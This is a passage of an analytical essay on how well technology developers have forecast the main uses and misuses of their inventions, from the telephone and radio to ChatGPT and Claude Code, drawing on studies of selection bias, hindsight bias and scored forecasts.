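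Some failures did not involve leaks. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter photographs of real women to show them nearly undressed. This kind of misuse had been public knowledge for eight years, so the harm was foreseen, but xAI did not address it even though it ran the service itself.

### Harm to vulnerable users

The early lists of misuses were worst at predicting harm to the people using the product. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded it by considering only cases in which someone set out to undermine the security of another person or group. The lists for GPT-2 and GPT-3 likewise describe malicious users who harm other people, and leave out users who mean no harm, such as a lonely teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot.

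In December 2021, about a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind warned in a long survey of the risks of language models that people might trust a humanlike program too much and tell it private things. OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in 2024, nearly two years after the launch.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them were already in distress and some may have got useful help, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed. But OpenAI's early preparations were mainly for propagandists, and this group is far larger than the staff of any known influence operation.

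The table scores the developers on each misuse, with what they did about it in place of the "built for" test.

| Misuse | Named before release | Emphasis | Early preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political disinformation | Yes, 2018 | Heavy | Length limits, detection |
| Fraud and phishing | Yes, 2018 | Heavy | Partly |
| Spam for medical products | Yes, as spam | Light | Partly |
| Racist role-play | Not found | None | Little |
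| Cheating | Yes, 2020 | Three words | Little |
| Sexual images | Yes, 2018 | One paragraph | Varied by company |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Yes, by DeepMind in 2021 | None in OpenAI's lists | Little |

Developers had named nearly every misuse in advance, but their emphasis was a poor guide to which harms would affect the most people. They focused on misuse by deliberate adversaries, especially foreign ones. This is probably in part because they consulted security experts, who specialize in such threats, and not schoolteachers or psychiatrists, who would have listed different misuses.

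### Prevented harms and false alarms

A developer can argue that a misuse it stressed stayed rare because the company prepared for it. If that is true, it is unfair to count the forecast as wrong. Brundage and colleagues forecast attacks that would follow "if adequate defenses are not developed", so a lack of attacks would not prove them wrong, because the defences may have been adequate. For example, they thought Reddit's crackdown had probably slowed the spread of deepfakes, but they had no comparison to show that it had.

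Safeguards may sometimes be the reason misuse stays low, so that explanation needs testing. One test is to remove the safeguard and see what happens. OpenAI more or less did this with GPT-2 in November 2019, when it let anyone download the full model after a nine-month delay. By May 2020, the company still knew of no successful misuse. Students had also built and published a similar model during the delay. The delay therefore almost certainly wasn't what had kept misuse low.

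The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, at least for that model. Delaying its release may still have been worthwhile as practice, and did little harm. The fear also had some basis, since researchers at Cornell found that readers thought GPT-2's best fake news stories were about as credible as real New York Times articles. But someone had to pick out those stories by hand, which cancelled out much of the work GPT-2 saved.

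The pilot study of longer texts was a better test, because OpenAI relaxed one limit without changing the model. A company could reasonably go further and relax a limit on essay length for a randomly chosen group of customers, but it would be reckless to do this with a safeguard against serious violence.

When a company can't safely remove a safeguard, it can count attempts at the misuse the safeguard is meant to prevent. If thousands of people try and the product refuses nearly all of them, the safeguard is preventing some misuse. If hardly anyone tries, the fear was probably exaggerated, although a well-known safeguard may also discourage people from trying. Companies have these records but seldom publish them in a form that allows this comparison.

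Outsiders can compare products instead. If a misuse is common with models that anyone can download but rare with a similarly capable product that has safeguards, the safeguards probably explain much of the difference.

A safeguard that works on one product may not prevent the harm. The Chinese official in OpenAI's February 2026 report asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but his later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

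A predicted misuse may also be rare because the forecast was early. Cyberattack is the clearest case. Brundage and colleagues reported in 2018 that 62% of people surveyed at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year, but they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used it. In 2022 OpenAI had prepared for malware but was writing about medical spam. Someone scoring the forecasts then could reasonably have called the warnings overblown. By September 2026, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic was reporting that AI had removed state-sponsored hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The forecast looked sound by then, so a scorer has to fix the date for judging a misuse, just as for a main use.

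## Whether developers miss the main use more often than not

Edison ranked dictation above music, telephone managers spent forty years discouraging gossip, and Lawrence Roberts planned the ARPANET without thinking messages important. These stories are true, but they can't show how often developers miss the main use of what they build, because people retell forecasts that failed and forget most of those that were right. Anyone who reads the stories together will probably conclude that developers usually miss it.

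### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Suppose developers have made 100 forecasts of how their technologies would be used, and 30 missed the main use. Writers retell a miss with probability 0.8 and a hit with probability 0.1, so they will retell about 24 of the misses and 7 of the hits. A reader who collects all 31 stories will find that 77% are misses, although the true rate is 30%. Collecting more stories wouldn't correct this error. With 1,000 forecasts, the reader would have about 310 stories, and 77% would still be misses.

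The distortion from retelling misses more often is easier to correct using odds. If the true odds of a miss are 3 to 7 and writers are eight times as likely to retell a miss, the odds among the retold stories are 24 to 7. Dividing by eight recovers the true odds, but nobody has measured how much more likely writers actually are to retell a miss. If 90% of the stories in a book are misses, the true rate is 82% when writers are twice as likely to retell a miss, 53% when they are eight times as likely, and 31% when they are twenty times as likely.

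Collections of failed predictions also mix developers with outsiders. *Bad Tech Predictions*, on the University of Notre Dame's website, lists predictions by Charlie Chaplin about cinema, the New York Times about rockets and a film executive about television, along with Thomas Watson's prediction of a market for five computers. None of these is a developer's forecast of how people would use its own product. Quartz nevertheless concludes from a similar list that experts are "systematically wrong" about several things, including primary use cases. One of its examples is the prediction that people would use the telephone mainly to hear music and lectures. Some people did predict that, but Bell expected conversation. Even Rosenberg, whose scholarly work argued that people fail to foresee uses, admitted that he had chosen his examples selectively.

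Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, checked the dozens of predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells and judged about 80% of them at least partly right. Grading the whole book kept him from picking only its best predictions, but his choice of Wells may itself have been selective. According to the blog Cold Takes, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half their predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%.

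The programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing the forecasters himself. All of them had poor records. For contrast, he picked some better forecasters from memory, which he says may have biased the comparison. They included the early leaders of Microsoft, whom he credits with "uncanny accuracy" about which technologies would matter most, although they were too vague about dates for him to score. Developers rarely get such praise on the ranking test, but picking good forecasters from memory leaves out the developers who predicted badly.

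Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about forecasts of ten years or more also rely on a few examples. Writers cite successes to argue that such forecasting is possible, or failures to argue that it is hopeless.

### Judging a forecast after the fact

Even if a scorer found a typical set of forecasts, they would still know how each technology turned out. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, can therefore affect the scores.

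The best evidence of hindsight bias about inventions comes from patent law, because an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person beforehand. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, describes experiments in which he told mock jurors about the state of a field, earlier products and the problem that a real inventor was working on. Half the jurors also read one sentence that revealed the solution. For a device that taught baseball skills, 34% of the jurors who had not seen the solution thought it would be obvious, compared with 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. Instructions that warned jurors about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

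Anyone scoring Apple's 1977 advertisement already knows how people came to use personal computers. Budgets and letters now seem like obvious uses, so Apple looks foolish for suggesting recipes. Hindsight can also make a scorer too generous. When Sam Altman wrote that assistants would "give advice", the phrase could have meant almost anything. It now looks like a precise forecast partly because OpenAI's economists later called one of their largest categories "practical guidance".

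Reading predictions generously can greatly raise their accuracy score. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support that figure, and found that 7% were accurate.

The problem may be worse for new kinds of technology, and general-purpose technologies are especially unfamiliar when they launch. Tan (2023) argues in *The Road Not Taken* that an inventor in an unfamiliar field faces many plausible paths, and that an examiner who knows which one worked struggles to see why anyone would have preferred the others. He supports this with patent applications that examiners rejected as obvious and then reconsidered when the applicants objected.

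Psychologists are less sure how strong the bias is in general. Baruch Fischhoff began much of this research in 1975 with experiments in which he asked people to judge how likely various outcomes of historical events had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat those experiments, lists a successful one with 890 participants, in which the bias was a moderately large 0.6 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, which may be reports of the same experiment. Mandel's results are more relevant to scoring inventions, though he used simple products and people with no technical training.

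Hindsight also affects developers' own memories. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used a survey that had asked Americans who were starting a business how likely it was to be operating in five years. The 198 who later gave up had put their chances at 77% on average, but when interviewers asked what they had thought at the outset, they remembered 59%. The later question asked about the chance of becoming an operating business at all, which ought to be easier to achieve, so the difference in wording probably made the bias look smaller. Having run a business before made no clear difference to the bias.

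These founders remembered their predictions as more accurate than they were. In his retrospective on the ARPANET, Roberts likewise gave email more importance than he had in his original plan. This is another reason to score predictions using documents from the time rather than memoirs.

### Studies that graded whole sets of forecasts

A few researchers have dealt with selection bias by choosing a set of forecasts and grading every one they could check. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. This standard is lenient, because a prediction without a deadline can be counted as on the way indefinitely.

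Wise also found that expertise in the field didn't help, and that general technical expertise helped weakly at best. This counts against the idea that developers should forecast well because they understand the technology. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also control the design and see early customers, while outside experts do not. In Wise's study, predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

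In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded these forecasts. Eight judges rated each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosions.

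A single judge could fail a forecast. If seven judges gave it a 2 (a good prediction that had come true) and the eighth gave it a 3 ("not yet"), it averaged 2.125 and failed. Even so, Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

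Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. He thinks this is because steady trends towards greater capability and lower cost were already visible in 1967. When Douglas Hartree judged in the late 1940s how many computers Britain needed, he had no such trend to extend.

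The 80% figure is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but it is weak evidence that forecasters can predict main uses. One of the four best-rated items was "pervasive business use of computers". By then IBM had been selling thousands of office computers for years, and the forecast doesn't specify what businesses would do with them. Another was cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, which is a forecast of capability and price.

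*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), produced for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these studies. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 reports by governments, the United Nations, research institutes and other organisations, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 152 of the 435 succeeded (35%), including 47 of the 128 about technology (37%).

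The success rate is uncertain because many forecasts were never checked. The team judged another 326 specific enough to grade, but ran out of time or couldn't find good evidence. If all of those were wrong, the success rate would fall to 20%, and if all were right, it would rise to 63%. Neither is likely, but forecasts that are hard to check may well differ in accuracy from those that are easy to check.

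Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on asking experts. This seems to be only weak support for Wise's view of expertise, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one flawed report, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964. For example, it forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

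It is also hard to say whether 35% is good. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming an event was equally likely to happen at any point in a long period. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find that baseline convincing. Someone with no special knowledge can do much better than chance on a question such as whether the world's population will grow.

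None of these samples consists of developers' forecasts of how their own products would be used. Kahn and Wiener ran studies at a think tank, and most of Mullins's reports came from governments and international bodies. Two reports by NASA come closest, since the agency builds spacecraft or pays for them, and 34 of their 65 checked forecasts succeeded. But such forecasts are often about capability rather than use. For example, a 1975 forecast in Mullins's collection was that a NASA satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000, with no mention of whose data it would be or what it would be for.

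### Adding up the scores

Only the scores for individual developers bear directly on the question, and there are few of them. The ARPANET's main use in 1974, measured by number of actions, was mail. Roberts named mail as a use but ranked it low and at first built nothing for it. Licklider and Taylor put communication first but expected people to share files instead of passing messages, so they get "partly" on every test. The web's main use, measured by visits, is looking things up. Berners-Lee passes all three tests because his proposal was entirely about that use and he built the system for it.

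The table combines these results with the ratings for the telephone, the computer and AI products. It leaves out Edison's phonograph, which was not a general-purpose technology. It also leaves out ELIZA and the ChatGPT launch announcement, which came with no forecast of use.

| Technology | Forecasts | Named | Ranked first | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 2 | 2 yes | 1 no, 1 no result | 1 partly, 1 no |
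| Computer | 7 | 4 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 1 yes, 3 no, 3 no result | 1 yes, 3 partly, 3 no |
| Internet and web | 3 | 2 yes, 1 partly | 1 yes, 1 partly, 1 no | 1 yes, 1 partly, 1 no |
| AI products | 5 | 5 yes | 2 yes, 1 partly, 2 no result | 2 yes, 3 partly |
| Total | 17 | 13 yes, 3 partly, 1 no | 4 yes, 2 partly, 5 no, 6 no result | 4 yes, 8 partly, 5 no |

Only one of the seventeen, Apple in 1977, failed to name the main use at all. This is weak evidence that developers systematically miss it, though naming the use is the easiest test to pass.

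The ranking test gives a much less certain answer. Five of the eleven forecasts with a result are noes (45%). Counting "partly" as a miss raises the total to seven (64%). If the web is measured by bytes, its main use is video and Berners-Lee's yes becomes a no, which brings the plain noes to six out of eleven (55%). Whether developers miss more often than not can therefore depend on how one measures a single case.

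The cases also overlap, since Licklider and OpenAI each appear twice and Taylor was Roberts's boss. Without the two single-purpose products, Claude Code and Character.AI, five of the nine remaining ranking results are noes. Selection bias affects this table too, because all seventeen forecasts come from people or companies famous enough that someone kept and discussed what they said.

### How little a small count proves

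If we count one developer for each technology, three of the four missed the main use. Aiken, Roberts and the telephone managers failed the ranking test, and Anthropic passed it with Claude Code. That sounds like strong evidence that developers usually miss.

If we start by treating every miss rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), each miss multiplies the relative probability of a rate *p* by *p*, and each hit multiplies it by 1 − *p*. After three misses and one hit, the probability of each rate is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*). The middle 90% of this distribution runs from a miss rate of about 34% to about 92%. There is an 81% chance that the rate is above one half, which is weak evidence that developers miss the main use more often than not.

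A different choice of cases from the same table gives one miss in four. Jobs, Berners-Lee and Anthropic passed the ranking test, and the telephone managers failed it. The interval is then about 0.08 to 0.66. All eleven ranking results include five misses, which gives an interval of about 0.25 to 0.68. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and typical.

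### A study that would settle the matter

If the true rate at which developers miss the main use is near one half, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence would take about 70 independent cases. Getting within five points would take about 270. Economists' usual lists of general-purpose technologies are much shorter than that, so the study would also have to include ordinary inventions with several possible uses, such as lasers and drones, and then check whether the broadest technologies gave different results.

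To estimate how often developers miss the main use, researchers should draw technologies at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the product categories a statistics office added over several decades. They should keep products that sold badly. A company that builds for the right use is more likely to succeed, so a sample of successes would make developers look better at predicting uses than they are.

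For each past technology, the researchers would look for the same documents: the first patent, the first funding request, the launch announcement and any interviews from the first year. One team would list the uses the developer named, in order, without knowing how the technology turned out. Another team, which had not seen the forecasts, would identify the main use from sales or usage records, using a measure and date the researchers had fixed beforehand. Keeping the teams apart is better than telling them to ignore what they know, since warnings didn't work on Mandel's jurors.

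Scorers will already know what happened to well-known technologies such as the telephone. A review by Roese and Vohs (2012) reports that hindsight bias weakens when people consider other explanations for an outcome. Before scoring Bell, for example, each scorer could write a paragraph on how telephone concerts might have become more popular than conversation. The researchers could also measure the remaining bias as Mandel did, by giving the same obscure forecasts to two groups of scorers and telling only one group what happened.

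Future technologies would give better evidence, because the researchers could ask developers for exactly the forecast they needed. At launch, each developer would estimate the probability that each use on a list would be the main one, by a stated measure on a stated date. No case would then have to be recorded as "no result". The answers should stay sealed until that date so that nobody could use them as advertising.

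Suppose the list has three uses, and a developer gives 70% to offices, 20% to homes and 10% to schools, while an outsider gives 40%, 40% and 20%. Homes turn out to be the main use. A common scoring rule squares the difference between each probability and the result, which is 1 for homes and 0 for the others, and adds up the squares. The developer scores 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14 and the outsider 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.56, where lower is better. Under this rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probabilities he believes.

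A developer's score means little unless outsiders answer the same questions in the same week. These outsiders should include rivals, likely customers, journalists and professional forecasters. Pool compared developers with outsiders, but only for the telephone. The study should also test whether developers' forecasts add anything by comparing them with a simple rule, such as assuming that the first customers' most common use will stay the main use.

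The researchers could also find out why developers do better or worse than outsiders by giving the developer's early usage records to some of the outsiders, chosen at random. If those outsiders then forecast as well as the developer, its advantage came from the records. If they still do worse, the developer probably gains something from understanding the technology or controlling the product.

The main drawback of such a study is how long it would take. Muehlhauser points out that experiments on forecasts of ten years or more take at least ten years, and many of the companies would have closed or changed hands by then. A study of AI products would be quicker, because the leading uses of ChatGPT changed places within about two years and both OpenAI and Anthropic already publish breakdowns of use. Either company could seal a forecast of its next product's largest category of use at launch,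 and anybody could score it against the published figures a year later.

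## Why main uses are hard to foresee

Most developers have named the eventual main use of their technology, but nearly half of those who ranked the uses put something else first. Rosenberg offered the best-known explanation of such errors in his 1996 paper. He gave five reasons why people struggle to predict what others will do with an invention, even after they know that it works:

- It starts in a primitive state.
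- It may depend on other inventions that don't exist yet.
- People see it as an addition to the system they already have.
- Its inventors built it to solve one narrow problem.
- Somebody has to recognise a human need that it could meet.

Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal" and said he had deliberately chosen cases that included many of the twentieth century's most important innovations. The economist Luc Soete, replying to him at the same conference, suspected that historians are interested in some technologies because their effects were so unexpected, which would be another selection bias. Documents from the time also make several of Rosenberg's cases look less like failures of prediction than he suggested.

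### The transistor's primitive start

The transistor amplifies or switches an electric current, a job that fragile, power-hungry vacuum tubes did before it. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, announced it on 30 June 1948, according to Computer History Museum's *1947*. The New York Times gave the news fewer than 40 lines on page 46 (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Cold Reaction by Newspapers toward Big Invention* reproduces the report). But the report's first sentence, which IT History Society quotes, was about "several applications in radio where a vacuum tube ordinarily is employed". Rosenberg therefore understated the report when he wrote that the Times suggested the transistor might improve hearing aids, "but nothing more". He also dated the announcement to December 1947, when the inventors had only shown the transistor to their managers.

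Bell showed reporters transistor amplifiers for telephone and television signals, as well as a radio receiver with eleven transistors and no tubes, according to *The Transistor* (1948), an article in the trade magazine Electronics. Time's *Little Brain Cell* predicted that telephone circuits would be the first practical use. *The Transistor* also predicted uses in hearing aids, portable radios and large computers, and said that transistors would eventually cost less than tubes.

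The writers were right to suggest computers, since almost all of today's transistors are in digital chips. They reasoned that engineers could pack many transistors together without overheating because a transistor has no filament to heat. They estimated that each one used a tenth of a watt. At that rate, transistors in place of the ENIAC's 18,000 tubes would have drawn about 1.8 kilowatts, while the ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts.

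The transistor of 1948 delivered at most 25 thousandths of a watt, added more electrical noise than a vacuum tube and worked only at lower radio frequencies. An engineer could list computers as a use and still reasonably expect most transistors to end up in telephone equipment. To rank computers first, the engineer would have had to predict decades of improvement in a device that no factory was making yet.

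In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it expected the engine to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

### Lasers before good optical fibre

Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow worked out the principles of the laser in 1958, when Schawlow worked at Bell Laboratories and Townes advised it. In *Quantum Electronics and Surprise in Development of Technology* (1968), quoted by Rosenberg, Townes recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent their work. The lawyers said that the invention hardly concerned a telephone company because light waves had "never been of any importance to communications".

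The lawyers soon gave way. The patent that Bell received in 1960 is titled "Masers and Maser Communications System" (people first called the laser an optical maser), so Bell had named communication as a use by the year the first laser worked. The refusal was only one department's view, and we know of it only through Townes's memory. In 2009 he told a similar story about the maser, the laser's microwave forerunner, according to USC Viterbi's *Nobel Laureate Charles Townes Keynotes EE Department Jack Munushian Lecture* (2009). Either much the same thing happened twice or he had merged the two events.

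The lawyers were partly right, because a laser was of little use to a telephone company without a complementary technology, clear optical fibre. Fog and rain block a laser beam in the open air, and the optical fibre of the early 1960s lost about 99% of the light within 20 metres. In 1970 glassmakers produced fibre that carried light for a kilometre with the same loss. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once in 1966, and the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988. Someone in 1958 could have foreseen how important lasers would be to telephony only by also expecting glass to become fifty times clearer.

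Fibre also proved the forecast for communications satellites wrong. The satellites worked as well as their builders had promised, and their prospects seemed excellent until the 1980s, when fibre gave telephone companies a cheap and reliable alternative.

### Radio as a better telegraph

Rosenberg writes that in the 1830s and 1840s people saw railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground didn't suit a canal. He thought Guglielmo Marconi made a similar mistake in expecting radio mainly to carry private messages where nobody could run a wire. Marconi did see radio's value at sea very early and formed a company for maritime radio in 1900, according to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science.

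In an American prospectus from about 1907, the people selling shares in Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company called it "a mistaken notion" that wireless worked only over water. They expected it to replace undersea cables altogether, since a pair of transatlantic stations cost less than $400,000 and a cable about $4 million. Rosenberg's description of wireless as a supplement to the cables is too narrow to cover this expectation.

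Radio's early developers still thought of it as telegraphy. They expected customers who wanted to reach one other person and would pay by the word. Anybody with a receiver could listen in, which was a fault for those customers but is what makes broadcasting possible. Marconi's company was already close to broadcasting, because it sent news to ocean liners for the newspapers they printed on board, but it treated this as a press service.

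### The steam engine as a mine pump

Inventors often start with a narrow problem. Rosenberg gives the example of the steam engine, which British inventors built to pump water out of flooded mines. People long regarded it only as a pump, but engineers later adapted it for textile mills, ironworks and ships. In the United States before the Civil War, its main use was transport.

The steam engine's inventors did have other uses in mind, however. Thomas Savery's 1698 English patent for raising water by fire listed three uses: draining mines, supplying towns with water, and driving mills that had neither a stream nor a steady wind. Matthew Boulton, the business partner of the engineer James Watt, expected mill owners to buy an engine that could turn machinery, and in 1781 he urged Watt to design one. Watt's 1784 patent described a steam carriage, though he never built one.

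Steam engines were first used in mines because even a bad engine was useful there. Early engines burned so much coal that they made little sense except at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. Their up-and-down motion also suited pumps but not mills, which need a turning shaft. Anyone who counted steam engines in 1750 would have concluded that their main use was pumping.

Doctors can also find uses for a medicine that its developers did not foresee. According to Rosenberg, drug companies introduced beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s doctors were prescribing them for more than 20 disorders.

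### Sarnoff, De Forest and music at home

Rosenberg's example of someone who recognised a human need is David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company and then for its successor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Sarnoff proposed a "Radio Music Box", a simple receiver that would sit on the living-room table and bring families concerts, lectures and baseball scores. He thought that if a million families bought one at $75, the company would take in $75 million.

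This was a remarkably good estimate. American Heritage's *1920s Radio Corporation Of America* (2026) puts sales at more than $80 million by the mid-1920s. Sarnoff said he wrote the forecast in 1915, but earlyradiohistory.us, a website about early American radio, reports that a search of his papers found only a short memo from November 1916 about a "music box scheme". The detailed text may not have existed before January 1920. Regular commercial broadcasting had still not begun by then, but the prediction would have been less daring.

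Sarnoff also had an example in the city where he worked. Telephony's *Wireless Transmission of News* (1916) describes how the inventor Lee De Forest was transmitting music and war bulletins from the Bronx every evening to amateurs with receivers.

De Forest had predicted broadcasting years earlier. *De Forest Tells of a New Wireless* (New York Times, 1909) reports that at a dinner with his financiers he looked forward to opera in every home, and to news "and even advertising" by radio. But he first discussed ships and long-distance calls. He expected every ship above a certain size to carry a radio-telephone within five years, but gave no date for opera. He apparently ranked broadcasting, which became radio's main use, below messages.

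Sarnoff expected sales of receivers to pay for programmes, but RCA later decided it could not finance broadcasting without advertisements.

RCA was slow to take up Sarnoff's idea for a radio music box. In *A Young Man Named Sarnoff*, Lang recalls auditing the company in the summer of 1920, when, judging by its budget, it would always be in the business of sending messages across oceans. According to Time's *The General*, its directors would risk only $2,000 on the music box until Sarnoff gave them a demonstration.

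People were already buying pianos and phonographs, so it was easy to see that they wanted music at home. Sarnoff's contribution was to work out a product and a price. Rosenberg gives a similar account of the video recorder. American companies first designed it for television stations, although some of their developers knew that households might want one. Their Japanese competitors were more confident of making it cheap enough. The Americans had underrated a use they knew about, rather than failed to imagine it.

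### Inventive users and interested developers

Rosenberg pays less attention to users, who often find new uses themselves. In a 1976 study of scientific instruments, Eric von Hippel found that users had invented about 80% of the most valuable improvements, and had built and tested them before any manufacturer did. He later described "lead users", who have a need months or years before most other customers and stand to gain a lot from meeting it. Dan Bricklin is a good example. He had budgets to recalculate at business school before he helped write VisiCalc.

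The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to most products, because scientists who use instruments are unusually able to rebuild them. Still, a developer may do better to look for lead users than to imagine their problems.

Developers can also gain money and attention from some forecasts. In its prospectus, Marconi's company warned buyers that the share price could change hourly, and promised more than $10 million a year in profit once its transatlantic service matched the cables. The company estimated that the cables carried about 100,000 words a day at 25 cents each, or $9.1 million a year. It expected $1.7 million from two other services, so to reach $10 million it would have needed a transatlantic profit equal to about nine tenths of the cables' entire revenue.

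The need to raise money may explain why a developer would rank the wrong use first, as well as why he would exaggerate. Investors could look up what the cables earned, but broadcasting had no earnings because nobody had yet found a way to charge for it. A developer who needs money soon therefore has good reason to talk about an existing market, whatever he privately expects. De Forest's speech may reflect what his financiers wanted to hear more than his own ranking of the uses.

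### Why some forecasts succeed

Developers can help make their forecasts come true. The first commercial product with a transistor was a hearing aid, which went on sale in late 1952 for $229.50. Within months a competitor was selling one for $74.50. PBS's *Hearing Aid* partly credits AT&T for this first use, because the company let hearing-aid makers use its transistor patents free of charge in honour of Alexander Graham Bell, who had worked with deaf people. AT&T's waiver influenced the transistor's first commercial use, but it did not make hearing aids the main use.

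Sarnoff had more control because he helped run the company that sold the receivers and, from 1926, the network that supplied their programmes. The accuracy of his forecast therefore partly reflects how well he carried out his own plan. Telephone managers also controlled their product, but customers still used it to gossip, so it seems much easier to promote a use that people want than to suppress one.

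Some forecasts succeed because they extend a steady trend. Soete contrasted drug research, which involves a lot of trial and error, with chip design, where engineers could expect each generation to be smaller and cheaper than the last. This fits Albright's finding that forecasts about computers and communication did best. The trend in chips was partly self-fulfilling, since chipmakers planned their factories around the improvement they expected.

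A trend is most useful for dating a use that people already want. Suppose a service costs $1,600 an hour, customers would pay $100, and the cost halves every two years. The cost must fall sixteenfold, which takes four halvings, so the service should become affordable in about eight years. More generally:

wait = halving time × log₂(present cost ÷ acceptable cost)

The formula can't suggest a use that nobody has thought of. It also gives the wrong date if a necessary complementary technology is late.

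### Smooth trends and surprising abilities in AI

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued early on that AI models combine predictable improvement with surprises. It came from Anthropic, which had not yet released a product. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, had fallen smoothly as developers increased its size, data and computing. A company could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would be on average, and so justify paying for it, but could not predict which particular abilities the model would gain.

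Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example of an ability that is hard to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The researchers compared predicting a specific ability to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting the average over a season.

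Researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the researchers thought no language model should perform. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program for the same purpose. When the defendant's description included race, the model was also more biased than COMPAS on one measure, the ratio of Black to white defendants it wrongly predicted would reoffend.

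This experiment is evidence of an ability that nobody had designed, but it doesn't show a surprising use, because nobody was using the model that way. The paper's better example of a surprising use is the adventure game AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3. Players found they could steer the game away from fantasy and discuss anything with it, so a product made for one purpose gave them access to a general model.

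Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the apparently sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. If *p* rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, almost exactly as it did for GPT-3. The model has improved steadily, and someone who scored each digit separately would have foreseen the jump.

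In 2023, OpenAI similarly reported predicting GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Such methods make abilities easier to forecast, but only those that somebody has thought to test. Users also care whether the whole answer is right. Few people want a calculator that is right 8% of the time, so demand may jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

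Developers can forecast a technology's broad uses well even when its specific abilities surprise them. OpenAI named writing and question answering as uses for its early models, and people did use them for both. OpenAI didn't need to know which arithmetic problems GPT-3 could solve to make that forecast.

### Which causes apply to AI models

Rosenberg's first cause applies strongly to AI because models may be much better within a year. This rapid improvement also lets developers correct their forecasts sooner.

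Chatbots depended less on new complementary technologies, because hundreds of millions of people already had phones and internet connections when the first ones appeared. AI that does office work depends on them more, since it needs access to a firm's files and often a change in how the staff work. Rosenberg notes that the share of American factories using electric power took twenty years to rise from about 25% in 1910 to 75%, largely because owners had to redesign their buildings. AI could take as long for similar reasons, though Soete distrusted such comparisons even for computers, because their prices had fallen faster than electricity's. His objection applies at least as well to AI.

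The two causes that depend on a developer's starting point seem to apply only weakly to general chatbots. OpenAI's early lists mostly described improvements to existing software, such as better translation and search, but they included uses that became common. The company also didn't build GPT-3 for one narrow problem. Anthropic, however, built Claude Code for a particular job, and programmers soon found other uses for it.

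Recognising needs is still difficult, mainly when the need is personal, as OpenAI found with emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

AI developers can learn from users much more easily than earlier developers could. A telephone manager in 1909 had to listen in on calls at one exchange, while OpenAI's economists could sort more than a million conversations automatically. A company can notice a new use within days if it looks. But its records contain nothing about a use that the product can't yet support.

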